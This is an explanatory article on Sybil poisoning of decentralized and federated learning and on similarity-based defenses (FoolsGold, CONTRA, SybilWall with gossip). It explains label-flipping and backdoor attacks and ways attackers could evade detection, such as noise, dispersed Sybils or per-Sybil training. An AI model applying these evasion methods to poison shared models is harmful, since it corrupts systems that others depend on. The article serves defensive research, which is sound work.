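# Similarity-based aggregation and probabilistic gossip as defenses against Sybil poisoning in decentralized learning

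## How decentralized learning works and how Sybils poison it

Decentralized learning trains a machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. Each computer, or node, keeps its own data, trains its own copy of the model and exchanges the result with a few neighboring nodes. In an open network, an attacker can join under many false identities, known as Sybils, to gain more influence than one participant should have. Similarity-based aggregation defends against this attack by giving little weight to contributions that resemble each other too closely. Probabilistic gossip, a second defense, passes contributions on beyond direct neighbors so that each node has more of them to compare.

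### Training with a server

Decentralized learning grew out of federated learning, which does use a server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for phones, which hold messages and photos that their owners may not want to upload. The data stays on the phone and only the model travels. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, has four steps:

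1. The server picks a random group of nodes and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these nodes trains the model on its own data for a set number of passes.
3. Each node sends its trained model back.
4. The server averages the models it receives, and the average becomes the new shared model.

The average gives more weight to nodes with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

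Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that node $k$ sends back in the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples at that node, and $n$ is the total. If a node with 300 examples returns 0.2 for some parameter and a node with 100 examples returns 0.6, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Averaging two neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The average was useless when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, participants therefore start each round from the same model.

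An aggregation rule is a function that combines several received updates into one model. FedAvg is the most widely used rule in federated learning, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). FedAvg has no protection against a dishonest participant, and even $n_k$ is reported by the node itself.

### Training without a server

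The server is a bottleneck because it has to receive, store and combine every model in every round, and if it fails, training stops. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes a training loop that replaces the server. Every node trains its current model on its private data, sends the trained model to its neighbors, and combines its own model with those it receives. It starts the next round from the combined model.

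An early algorithm of this kind appears in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (2017). *Communication Compression for Decentralized Training* (2018) gives its averaging step as

$$x^{(i)} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\, x^{(j)}$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the model of node $j$ and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives it. The weight is zero if the two nodes have no connection. Most of the defenses against poisoning are ways of choosing these weights.

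Each node runs this calculation with very little information. In Werthenbach and Pouwelse's experiments, 99 honest nodes train together and each has at most eight neighbors, so a node directly receives at most eight of the other 98 models. The rest reach it only in diluted form, through its neighbors' averages. If every node has eight neighbors and weighs all models equally, a neighbor's model makes up one ninth of the average. The model of a node two steps away, arriving a round later through a single shared neighbor, makes up one eighty-first. Training between the two averaging steps dilutes it further.

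A node also cannot tell how much of a neighbor's model comes from the latest training. A server can work this out because it sent each participant the starting model and can subtract it from the trained one. In decentralized learning, every node starts from a different mixture of models, and its neighbors receive only the trained result.

Gossip can fill part of the gap. In computer networks, gossip spreads information through repeated exchanges between neighbors or randomly chosen peers. Each node passes on what it has received, so after several rounds a message reaches nodes with no direct connection to its origin.

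### Uneven data

Data in such networks usually differs from node to node. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital in a polluted area, which records more respiratory disease than one in a clean area. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every node's examples come from the same source in the same proportions, and non-IID when its make-up differs between nodes.

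Researchers usually simulate uneven data across nodes by dividing up a public dataset. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew each node's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Its concentration parameter, α, sets how uneven the mixes are. A very large α gives every node the same mix, while an α near zero gives each node examples of only one class. They divided an image dataset of ten classes among 100 nodes and found that FedAvg's accuracy fell as α fell, to 30.1% in the most skewed settings, while centralized training reached 86.0%.

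Values of α from different papers can't always be compared directly. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α. With ten equally common classes, α = 1 in the first version is the same as α = 0.1 in the second. Papers also differ on what counts as uneven. The 2026 paper treats 0.5 as severe, while Werthenbach and Pouwelse use 0.1 as their default. The choice of α matters a good deal to a defender because it determines how much honest updates differ from one another even without an attack.

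### Poisoning and how to measure it

A Byzantine node may send anything, through fault or malice. Poisoning is deliberate Byzantine behavior and can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attacker tries to make the model perform badly in general, while a targeted attacker tries to cause one chosen kind of error and leave the rest of the model working to avoid notice.

Label flipping is one of two targeted attacks that recur throughout the research. The attacker trains on examples with the wrong label. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020), the attackers train on images of the handwritten digit 1, all labeled as 7. Werthenbach and Pouwelse swap the labels of two classes.

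In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to the training images and labels all of them with one target class. Fung and colleagues used a single white pixel in the bottom-right corner, again with the label 7. If $f$ is the function that adds the pattern and $t$ is the target class, the attacker replaces the dataset $D$ with

$$D' = \{(f(x), t) \mid (x, y) \in D\}$$

where $x$ is an image and $y$ its true label. The finished model reads ordinary images correctly and reads any image with the pixel as a 7.

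Werthenbach and Pouwelse measure an attack's effect by accuracy and attack score. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test examples that the model classifies correctly. The attack score is the share of targeted test examples on which the model makes the attacker's chosen error. They compute both right after aggregation and average them over all honest nodes' models.

A model can have high accuracy even when an attack has succeeded. If a test set has equal numbers of all ten digits and a model is perfect except that it reads every 1 as a 7, its accuracy is 90% and its attack score is 100%. A successful backdoor may not reduce accuracy on ordinary images at all. A clean model can also have an attack score above zero. The backdoor formula above includes images that are already 7s, so a clean model would score about 10% on the same test set by classifying them correctly.

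### Why false identities are hard to exclude

The simplest remedy would be to admit each participant only once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that this is practically impossible in a large open network without a trusted authority. The paper distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they appear under. A participant can get evidence that two identities belong to different entities from a trusted agency, its own tests, or other participants. The paper examines the last two sources, assuming there is no trusted agency.

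A test has to be a task that one entity could not perform for two identities at once, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. But computers differ in resources, so an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network must admit can pass the test about ρ times. For example, a machine as powerful as 50 phones can appear as 50 phones. The tests must also run simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can pass them one after another with the same machine and create an unlimited number of false identities.

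Vouching works no better. If a node accepts any newcomer that $q$ accepted identities vouch for, then $q$ colluding attackers can vouch for as many false identities as they like. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, even one weak attacker can present a new identity to each group of $q$ participants in turn. With 100 honest participants and $q$ = 5, the attacker gets 20 identities, each with enough participants vouching for it.

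Excluding Sybils would therefore require that all participants have nearly equal resources, that they all test every identity at the same moment, and that each newcomer be vouched for by more participants than are faulty in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. His model also assumes that messages always arrive and that nobody can block the network, so excluding Sybils is even harder under real conditions.

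By this argument, trusted certification is the only complete solution. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method of ensuring that each entity receives only one certificate, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person. The argument still allows partial measures. A network can make identities accountable or harder to obtain, or it can let Sybils in and limit their effect on the model.

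### How Sybils take over an average

Each added Sybil pulls a plain average further toward the attacker's value. Suppose a node averages its own model with those of four honest neighbors, and all five have the value 1 for some parameter. The attacker wants a negative value, so each Sybil sends −1. One Sybil lowers the average from 1 to 0.67, five bring it to 0, and ten bring it to −0.33.

An attacker with one identity could get the same −0.33 by sending −7, but a value that large stands out and is easy to clip. Extra identities let the attacker keep every update at an ordinary size. Limiting the number of neighbors helps somewhat. With a maximum of eight, the node in the example has room for only four Sybils, and the average stays at 0.11.

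Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured how Sybils affect FedAvg when a server and ten simulated hospitals train a model to predict patient deaths. They report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.874. Two Sybils that sent the same random vector reduced it to 0.826, and five reduced it to 0.568. In another test, the Sybils trained on realistic records with inverted labels. Five of these reduced the AUC to 0.741, and ten, half of all participants, reduced it to 0.250, so the model ranked patients largely in reverse. Results with five Sybils varied widely between runs. These attacks damage the model as a whole, so they illustrate the effect of the number of Sybils better than they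 illustrate targeted poisoning.

Without a server, the attacker also has to decide where to attach the Sybils. A connection between a Sybil and an honest node is an attack edge, and the attack-edge density φ is the average number of attack edges per honest node. In a network of 99 honest nodes, φ = 1 means 99 attack edges, which 13 Sybils can supply if each can have up to eight connections.

### Comparing updates by angle

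To a computer an update is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per parameter. One common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For $a$ = (3, 4) and $b$ = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A vector at a right angle to $a$, such as (−4, 3), has similarity 0 with it, and the opposite vector (−3, −4) has similarity −1.

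Cosine similarity ignores length. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as $a$ but points the same way, so its similarity with $a$ is 1. By ordinary distance, $b$ is closer to $a$, at about 1.4 units away compared with 5 for (6, 8). Defenses that compare angles can therefore identify a different pair of updates as most alike than defenses that compare distances.

FoolsGold, a defense by Fung and colleagues, measures the angles between participants' updates and treats unusually similar updates as a sign of Sybils. It runs on a server that receives every update. In a decentralized network, an attacker can attach ten Sybils to ten different nodes, so that each node receives only one of the ten matching updates and cannot compare it with the others. Werthenbach and Pouwelse added gossip to their defense, SybilWall, for this reason. Other researchers doubt that Sybils need to send similar updates.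 This leaves open how a node that sees only its neighbors' updates can tell ten participants from one participant with ten names.

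## The case for distrusting updates that are too alike

FoolsGold deals with an easier version of this problem, because its server can compare all the updates. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed the defense in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), and a revised version followed in 2020. They assume that Sybils' updates point the same way because they share one goal, while updates from honest nodes diverge because their data differ.

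Suppose each honest node holds images of a single digit. The node with the 3s sends updates that train the model to recognize a 3, and the node with the 8s sends quite different ones. The Sybils all hold 1s labeled as 7, so their updates all push the model toward classifying 1s as 7s, and FoolsGold checks for this similarity.

An attacker could try to make the Sybils' updates less alike. Fung and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack, because updates that point in different directions push less strongly toward the chosen error. They also found perturbations that cancel out when the server adds the updates together, and these weaken the attack much less.

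### Why not count attackers or test updates one by one

Many defenses against poisoning need an upper limit on the number of attackers, which is hard to set when one person can create identities at will. An attacker may also need very few identities. In an experiment with plain averaging, Fung and colleagues gave each of ten honest nodes data for a single digit. One Sybil with mislabeled 1s caused the model to misclassify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two Sybils raised this to 96.2%. Only one honest node held any 1s, so two Sybils could outweigh it even though honest nodes outnumbered them five to one. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

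Taking the median of each parameter instead of the average did not solve the problem, because an attacker with enough Sybils controls the median too. FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers, and extra Sybils make the attack easier to detect because each one adds more pairs of similar updates.

A server could also judge each update separately by checking whether it improves the model on trusted test data, an approach called RONI ("reject on negative influence"). Fung and colleagues tried it with ten honest nodes, five Sybils and 10,000 test images covering all ten digits. In every round, every node received a negative score except the honest one that held the 1s. A node with only 3s makes the model worse at the other digits for a while, so its update looks as harmful as an attack.

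FoolsGold requires an honest server that sees each update separately, which rules out secure aggregation, a privacy technique that shows the server only the combined result. Nodes must report in synchronized rounds. Each class must appear in at least one honest node's data, because otherwise the model has no correct examples of it to learn from. Fung and colleagues also leave aside attackers who send very large updates, which other defenses already catch.

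### From updates to weights

In each round, the server calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for every node and multiplies the node's update by it. The calculation starts with the node's history, the sum of everything it has sent so far:

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

Here $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the update from node $i$ in round $t$, and $T$ is the current round. The history matters because a node trains on a small random batch of its data each time, so two Sybils with the same goal can send different updates in any one round. Suppose one sends (1, 1) and then (1, −1), while the other sends (1, −1) and then (1, 1). Their updates are at right angles in each round, so the similarity is 0, but both histories add up to (2, 0), so the similarity of the histories is 1.

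Next, the server decides which parameters to compare. Some parameters affect neither the model's ordinary predictions nor the attack. In images of digits, for example, the pixels near the edge are nearly always black, so the parameters attached to them hardly matter. A Sybil can put arbitrary numbers there to look different from the other Sybils without weakening the attack. The server therefore gives more weight to parameters that are large in the model's output layer, or ignores those below a threshold. For deep networks, it compares only the output layer, because the effect of a parameter in an earlier layer is much harder to determine.

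The server then computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the histories of each pair of nodes. Fung and colleagues prefer angles to distances because an attacker can easily change the length of an update, whereas its direction reflects what the update is meant to do. The length of an honest update also depends on settings the server does not control, such as the node's learning rate.

For each node, the server records the highest similarity with any other node:

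$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

The server judges each node by its maximum similarity to any other node, so one close match is enough to make a node suspect. Adding identities can therefore never make an existing Sybil look less suspicious. If the server used the average over all nodes instead, an attacker could hide two matching Sybils among many unrelated identities.

An honest node may resemble the Sybils by accident, particularly if it holds real examples of the class that the attacker is aiming for. A node with genuine 7s and a Sybil with 1s labeled as 7 both push the model to answer 7 more often. FoolsGold has a step called pardoning for this case. A Sybil usually has another Sybil that matches it almost exactly, so its highest similarity is greater than that of the honest node. Whenever $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, the server reduces the similarity it counts against node $i$:

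$$c_{ij} \leftarrow c_{ij} \, \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

The reduction lowers the honest node's similarity to the Sybil but not the Sybil's similarity to the honest node. It has no effect on two Sybils with equal maximums.

The server now turns similarity into a score by subtracting the highest remaining value from 1, and divides all scores by the largest:

$$s_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \frac{s_i}{\max_j s_j}$$

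The division guarantees that at least one node keeps its full weight. It also protects honest nodes when there are no attackers. For example, if every pair of nodes has a similarity of 0.6, each node starts with a score of 0.4 and ends with 1.

The last step pushes scores toward the two ends of the scale with the logit function:

$$a_i = \kappa \left( \ln \frac{s_i}{1 - s_i} + 0.5 \right)$$

The server clips the results to the range 0 to 1. The confidence parameter κ controls how steep the function is. All the experiments use κ = 1, which gives a weight of 0 to any rescaled score below about 0.38 and a weight of 1 to any score above about 0.62.

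Without the logit step, a large enough group of Sybils could still outweigh the honest nodes. The Sybils' histories are rarely identical, so each might keep a weight of 0.02. At that weight, 990 Sybils would have a combined weight of 19.8, compared with 10 for ten honest nodes with a weight of 1 each. The logit step reduces each Sybil's weight, and so their combined weight, to exactly zero.

Finally, the server adds the current round's updates to the model, using each node's history only to weight its update.

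Fung and colleagues also give conditions under which training proceeds as if the Sybils were absent. At κ = 1, and ignoring the rescaling, the Sybils' similarity to each other has to be above about 0.62 and that of honest nodes below about 0.38. The proof assumes that all Sybils are moving toward the same ideal model, so their histories grow more alike over time. It therefore shows that the defense works if the premise is true, but experiments have to test the premise.

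### Five updates worked through

Take three honest nodes, A, B and C, and two Sybils, S1 and S2, with these similarities between their histories:

| | A | B | C | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **B** | 0.10 | – | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **C** | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **S1** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.98 |
| **S2** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 | – |

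A is the honest node that happens to resemble the Sybils. Its highest similarity is 0.30, while theirs is 0.98. Pardoning multiplies the 0.30 by 0.30/0.98, which reduces it to 0.09, so A's closest match is now B, at 0.10. B and C are each other's closest match at 0.15, and pardoning doesn't change that value because their maximums are equal. The two Sybils stay at 0.98.

| Node | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Score | Rescaled score | Weight |
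|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |
| S1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| S2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The logit formula gives about 3.3 for B and C, which the server cuts to 1, and about −3.3 for the Sybils, which it raises to 0. The new model includes the three honest updates in full and nothing from the attacker.

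A would have received full weight here even without pardoning, because its unpardoned score of 0.70 is well above the cut-off. Pardoning matters when the resemblance is stronger. If A's similarity to the Sybils were 0.70, its score without pardoning would be 0.30, or 0.35 after rescaling, and the server would discard its update. With pardoning, its score would be 0.50, or 0.59 after rescaling, and A would receive a weight of 0.86.

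### From one Sybil to 990

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), face photographs (VGGFace2), network traffic (KDDCup99) and Amazon product reviews. Each honest node held all the examples of one class, so there were 10 honest nodes for the digits, 10 for the faces, 23 for the traffic and 50 for the reviews. They used two neural networks for the faces, one with 727,000 parameters and one with 128 million, and a one-layer classifier for each of the other datasets.

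The attacks ranged from a single attacker to 990 Sybils against the ten honest nodes of the digit dataset. Others used five Sybils, or five groups of five, with each group aiming for a different error. On the traffic data, the attacker tried to make the model classify five kinds of malicious traffic as normal. FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks, including the one with 990 Sybils, and accuracy stayed high.

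In the preprint, Fung and colleagues also ran several variations with five Sybils. They tried every combination of true digit and wrong label, and the highest attack score was 2%. When the Sybils mixed correctly labeled images with the poisoned ones, the score never exceeded 0.3%. FoolsGold did slightly worse when the nodes trained on very small batches, because smaller batches make updates noisier. On the Amazon reviews, where each example has 10,000 features, the attack score reached 4.76% with batches of one review.

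These results come from favorable conditions. When each honest node has a class to itself, honest updates differ about as much as they can, and the Sybils stand out. Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold also worked when they spread the classes evenly over the nodes, though later researchers dispute this. The standard runs used neither the update history nor the weighting of important parameters, so comparing the updates of a single round was evidently enough against the simple attacks.

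A single attacker was the hardest case for FoolsGold because there was no second Sybil for its updates to match. In the traffic test, the server instead penalized an honest node whose updates resembled the attacker's, and the model got worse at that node's class. Similarly, in a backdoor test on the digits, the attack failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model missed many genuine 7s.

Converting scores to weights can make this worse. Suppose four honest nodes have a similarity of 0.6 with one another and a lone attacker resembles none of them. The attacker's score is 1 and each honest node's score is 0.4. Rescaling changes nothing because the highest score is already 1, and the logit step then gives each honest node a weight of about 0.1. The attacker keeps a weight of 1, so it has more influence than all four honest nodes together. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold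 with a defense against lone attackers, such as Multi-Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the rest.

### Removing one step at a time

Fung and colleagues also tested the effect of switching off the history, pardoning or the logit step, choosing a difficult case for each.

The experiment on update histories used five Sybils and the digit data. The Sybils' data was 80% poisoned and the rest correctly labeled, and they trained on one image at a time, so their updates varied a lot from round to round. The attack succeeded when the server compared only the current updates and failed when it compared update histories.

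They tested pardoning on the traffic data, with the attack that relabels five kinds of malicious traffic as normal. The attack failed with or without pardoning. Without it, however, the model made more errors both overall and on the target class, which indicates that the server was discarding honest updates. Pardoning therefore protects honest nodes but does little to stop the attacker.

In the test with 990 Sybils, the Sybils kept small weights when the logit step was removed, and those weights were enough for them to take over the model.

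Each of these tests covers one dataset and one attack, which Fung and colleagues chose because it should strain the step being tested. The tests confirm that each step works as intended, but they don't show how often a server would need it. The good results of the standard runs suggest that the history is unnecessary against Sybils that don't try to vary their updates.

Fung and colleagues limit their claim for FoolsGold to Sybils that train on the same poisoned data and remain in the network throughout. An attacker could also give each Sybil different data, make up updates without training, or coordinate the Sybils in every round. Sybils that leave and rejoin under new names are another difficulty, because the server can't connect them to their earlier updates.

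### Adding a reputation

*CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) keeps most of FoolsGold's calculation and adds a reputation for each node, so that suspicion carries over from one round to the next. Its networks are larger, and the server selects only a tenth of the nodes to train each round. The server can therefore penalize a node in two ways, by reducing its weight and by not selecting it again.

FoolsGold uses a node's single highest similarity, whereas CONTRA uses the average of its $k$ highest, called the alignment level. This gives less weight to a chance resemblance between two honest nodes. But the right $k$ depends on the number of attackers, so the server must estimate that number, which FoolsGold doesn't require. In the five-node example, $k$ = 2 would lower each Sybil's level from 0.98 to 0.64, because each Sybil has only one close match and its next most similar node is A.

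Every node starts with a reputation of 1. After each round, the server lowers the reputation of a participating node by a fixed amount if its alignment level is above a threshold, and raises it by the same amount otherwise. The amount is 0.1 for image data. The server then ranks the nodes by

$$p_i = C + \lambda r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the node's reputation, $C$ is the share of nodes that train in each round, and λ is a constant that Awan and colleagues set to $C(1 - C)$. With $C$ = 0.1, a node with full reputation has a value of 0.19 and one with no reputation has 0.10. The nodes with the highest values take part in the next round. Their weights come from the same steps as in FoolsGold: pardoning, inversion, rescaling and logit.

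Awan and colleagues compared the two defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (a set of small color photographs), and loan records. The image datasets had 100 nodes, and the loan data had 50, one for each US state. For the images, they drew each node's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is closer to real data than giving every node one class. The attackers flipped labels and made up between 5% and 50% of the nodes.

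| Average over all settings | FoolsGold | CONTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| Attack score | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Awan and colleagues describe this as a 70% reduction in attack success, but the attack score fell by only 2.3 percentage points because FoolsGold had already stopped most of the attacks. The two defenses differed more in accuracy. Without an attack or a defense, the three models averaged about 86%, so FoolsGold lost roughly ten percentage points and CONTRA about half as many. Awan and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's loss to its mistakenly penalizing honest nodes.

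The gap was wider for one backdoor attack. With a third of the nodes malicious, the attack score on MNIST was 18% under FoolsGold and 2.86% under CONTRA. On CIFAR-10 and the loan data, both defenses kept the score below 7%.

The comparison supports the basic idea, since both defenses block most label flipping with 100 nodes and more varied data. It is weaker evidence that reputation accounts for the improvement, because CONTRA also changes the similarity measure, and Awan and colleagues do not report results with only one of the two changes. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since it adds reputation to an existing defense, NNM, and the combination detected attackers about as well as NNM alone.

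CONTRA, like FoolsGold, is less effective against a lone attacker. When Awan and colleagues reduced the number of attackers from 20 to one, the attack score rose from 1.9% to 8.43%, and accuracy fell from 85.22% to 81.23%. Adding Multi-Krum lowered the attack score to 2.7%. Reputation also depends on stable identities. Since every newcomer starts with a reputation of 1, an attacker could replace discredited Sybils with new ones.

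### Recent evidence

New defenses are still compared with CONTRA, for example in *FedLAD* (2025). *KeTS* (2025) also uses cosine similarity, but the server compares each node's update with that node's previous one. If the similarity is below 0, the node has reversed direction, and the server sets its trust in that node to zero. This can expose a single attacker who starts out honest, which FoolsGold can't do. But it doesn't detect whether ten nodes are sending the same update, and an attacker who pursues one goal from the first round may look consistent.

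Tertulino and colleagues ran the clearest recent test of FoolsGold itself as part of their hospital experiments. They used the history, pardoning and the logit step but left out the weighting of important parameters. The Sybils joined in round 10 of 50.

When all Sybils sent the same random vector, FoolsGold gave them a weight of 0 from the first round of the attack. With 15 Sybils, which made up 60% of the participants, the AUC was 0.888, compared with 0.889 without an attack. No other defense that examines the updates themselves withstood the attack at every number of Sybils tested.

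Identical vectors are the easiest for a similarity test to catch. The Sybils with inverted labels are a better check, because they follow the same training procedure as the hospitals and their updates aren't identical. Ten of them reduced the AUC to 0.250 under plain averaging and to 0.186 when the server took the median. FoolsGold kept it at 0.892 and never gave the Sybils more than 4% of the total weight. Tertulino and colleagues' explanation, much like the one Fung and colleagues would give, is that the Sybils start from the same model and pursue the same inverted goal, so their updates come out alike. FoolsGold failed only when each Sybil added enough of its own random noise that the honest hospitals looked like the more similar group.

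## The case for comparing beyond direct neighbors

FoolsGold can catch Sybils only if at least two of them appear in the same comparison. A server that receives every update can compare them all, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse confirmed on CIFAR-10 that FoolsGold on a server resists Sybils much better than FedAvg. When each node instead ran FoolsGold on its own neighbors' models, the defense's success depended heavily on the network's layout.

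Suppose a sixth node, D, joins the five from the earlier example. Its neighbors are A, B and S1, while S2 is connected elsewhere. Among D's neighbors, the closest match for S1 is A, with a similarity of 0.30, so both get a rescaled score of 0.72, which is enough for full weight. If D also had S2's history, S1 would have a match at 0.98 and its weight would be zero.

| Neighbor of D | Highest similarity without S2 | Weight | Highest similarity with S2 | Weight |
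|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| S1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

If D also gives its own model full weight, S1 supplies a quarter of D's next model in the first case and nothing in the second. SybilWall, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse developed for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses gossip to deliver the missing history.

### What a node sends and compares

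In every round, a SybilWall node sends each neighbor two histories, its own and one it has received from another node, along with the number of steps the forwarded history has traveled. A history here is the sum of all the models a node has trained, whereas FoolsGold sums updates. SybilWall can't use updates because a node doesn't know which mixture of models its neighbor started from.

The message doesn't include the latest trained model, because the receiver can compute it by subtracting the neighbor's previous history from its current one. If some parameter in the history was 5.2 last round and is 6.1 now, its value in the neighbor's latest model is 0.9. A node that has been offline therefore skips one extra round, until it has two consecutive histories from each neighbor. Even without the latest model, each message contains two lists of numbers, each as long as the model.

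Each node stores the newest history it has seen from every other node, and it can drop old ones if the collection grows too large. It then runs FoolsGold's calculation on the stored histories, with two changes:

- The node leaves its own model out of the comparison and always gives it full weight, since the attacker can't interfere with its data or its training.
- Histories that arrive by gossip affect the weights of direct neighbors but never enter the average. A Sybil therefore can't use gossip to insert its model directly into the average of a node several steps away.

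A false history could still do damage through the weights. If a Sybil could alter the histories it forwards, it could make two honest nodes look almost identical, so the Sybils would stand out less. Each node therefore signs its history together with the round number, so any later change invalidates the signature. But a signature doesn't stop a Sybil from copying an honest node's history and signing it as its own.

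Werthenbach and Pouwelse also considered letting nodes request histories from distant nodes directly. They rejected this because a Sybil could then tailor its answers to make its group look more varied, and because some nodes are offline or unreachable from outside their own network. With gossip, a node's history can keep spreading while the node is offline.

### Choosing which history to forward

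A node forwards one history per neighbor per round, which it draws at random from its collection. Before the draw, it removes the neighbor's own history and any history that this neighbor supplied. Each remaining history has the weight

$$P(d) = \lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps the history has traveled and λ controls how strongly the node prefers histories from nearby. The chance of drawing a history is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Werthenbach and Pouwelse set λ to 0.8, so each extra step multiplies the weight by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45.

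Suppose a node can choose among 47 histories that have traveled one, two or three steps:

| Steps traveled | Number of histories | Chance of each | Chance of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.0% | 35% |
| 2 | 20 | 2.2% | 45% |
| 3 | 20 | 1.0% | 20% |

Each nearby history is more likely to be drawn than any distant one, but about two thirds of the draws go to distant histories because there are more of them.

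Detection can take many rounds. If A has the collection in the table and S2 is its neighbor, A has a 5% chance of forwarding S2's history to D in each round. D therefore waits 20 rounds on average, and S1 keeps its full weight in the meantime. The wait is shorter when Sybils are common. If D had seven honest neighbors, each connected to a Sybil other than S1, at least one of those Sybils' histories would reach D in about 30% of rounds, and D would wait three or four rounds on average.

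Werthenbach and Pouwelse favor nearby histories because they expect distant Sybils, whose influence is already diluted, to do little harm. This is a good reason not to worry about S2's effect on D, but D needs S2's history as evidence against S1. If both Sybils send the same model, that evidence is equally good whether S2 is two steps away or ten. An attacker may therefore benefit from the preference for nearby histories by spreading the Sybils far apart. However, nearby histories are usually more recent, which makes the comparison more accurate.

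### Small differences between models

Comparing models instead of updates makes all nodes look more alike. Suppose two honest nodes both start from the model (10, 0), and one trains it to (10, 1) while the other trains it to (10, −1). Their updates, (0, 1) and (0, −1), point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. The models have a similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, because most of each model comes from the shared starting point.

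FoolsGold's rescaling step can still separate Sybils from honest nodes when every similarity is high. If the honest nodes' highest similarity is 0.98 and a Sybil's is 0.999, their scores are 0.02 and 0.001. Rescaling changes these to 1 and 0.05, and the Sybil gets no weight. But this result depends on small differences in similarity. If the Sybil's highest similarity were 0.985, its rescaled score would be 0.75 and it would get full weight.

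Old histories could cause a difference of this size. Two Sybils that always send the same model have identical histories in any given round, but D has to compare S1's current history with an earlier one from S2. The age of a history matters less as training continues. A history that is 20 rounds old covers half of the training so far at round 40 and 93% of it at round 300.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse agree that a sum of updates would describe a node's behavior better. But neighbors would then have to trust each node to report its starting model truthfully, and a Sybil could forge its updates by inventing a starting model.

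### What the defense assumes about the attacker

The attacker in SybilWall's threat model can create any number of Sybils and attach them to whichever honest nodes it chooses, but the defense works only if the attacker is limited in other ways.

The most important assumption is that the Sybils' models resemble each other more than honest models do. Without a server, Sybils that took part normally would end each round with different models even if they shared the same poisoned data, because each has different neighbors and would start from a different mixture of models. Werthenbach and Pouwelse therefore also assume that the attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each Sybil, so it trains one model per round and sends it out from every Sybil.

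They mention click farms, which have many devices, as attackers that could break this assumption, but a much smaller attacker might also be able to. Training a model for each of the 13 Sybils needed for φ = 1 would take about as much computing power as 13 participants have. If the participants are phones, that isn't much, and Douceur's argument about unequal resources also applies.

Adding random noise takes even less computation because it requires no additional training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that Sybils could add noise to parameters that hardly affect the model, and leave filtering out such parameters to future work. Noise also defeated FoolsGold in the hospital experiments of Tertulino and colleagues.

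The number of connections per node must have an upper limit. Without one, the attacker could attach a single identity to all 99 honest nodes, giving φ = 1 with no second Sybil anywhere for a node to compare it with. A limit forces the attacker to use several identities, each of which is possible evidence against the others. Slow internet connections may impose this limit naturally. Otherwise, the network could look for nodes with too many connections by measuring response times or by following random paths, which pass through well-connected nodes more often.

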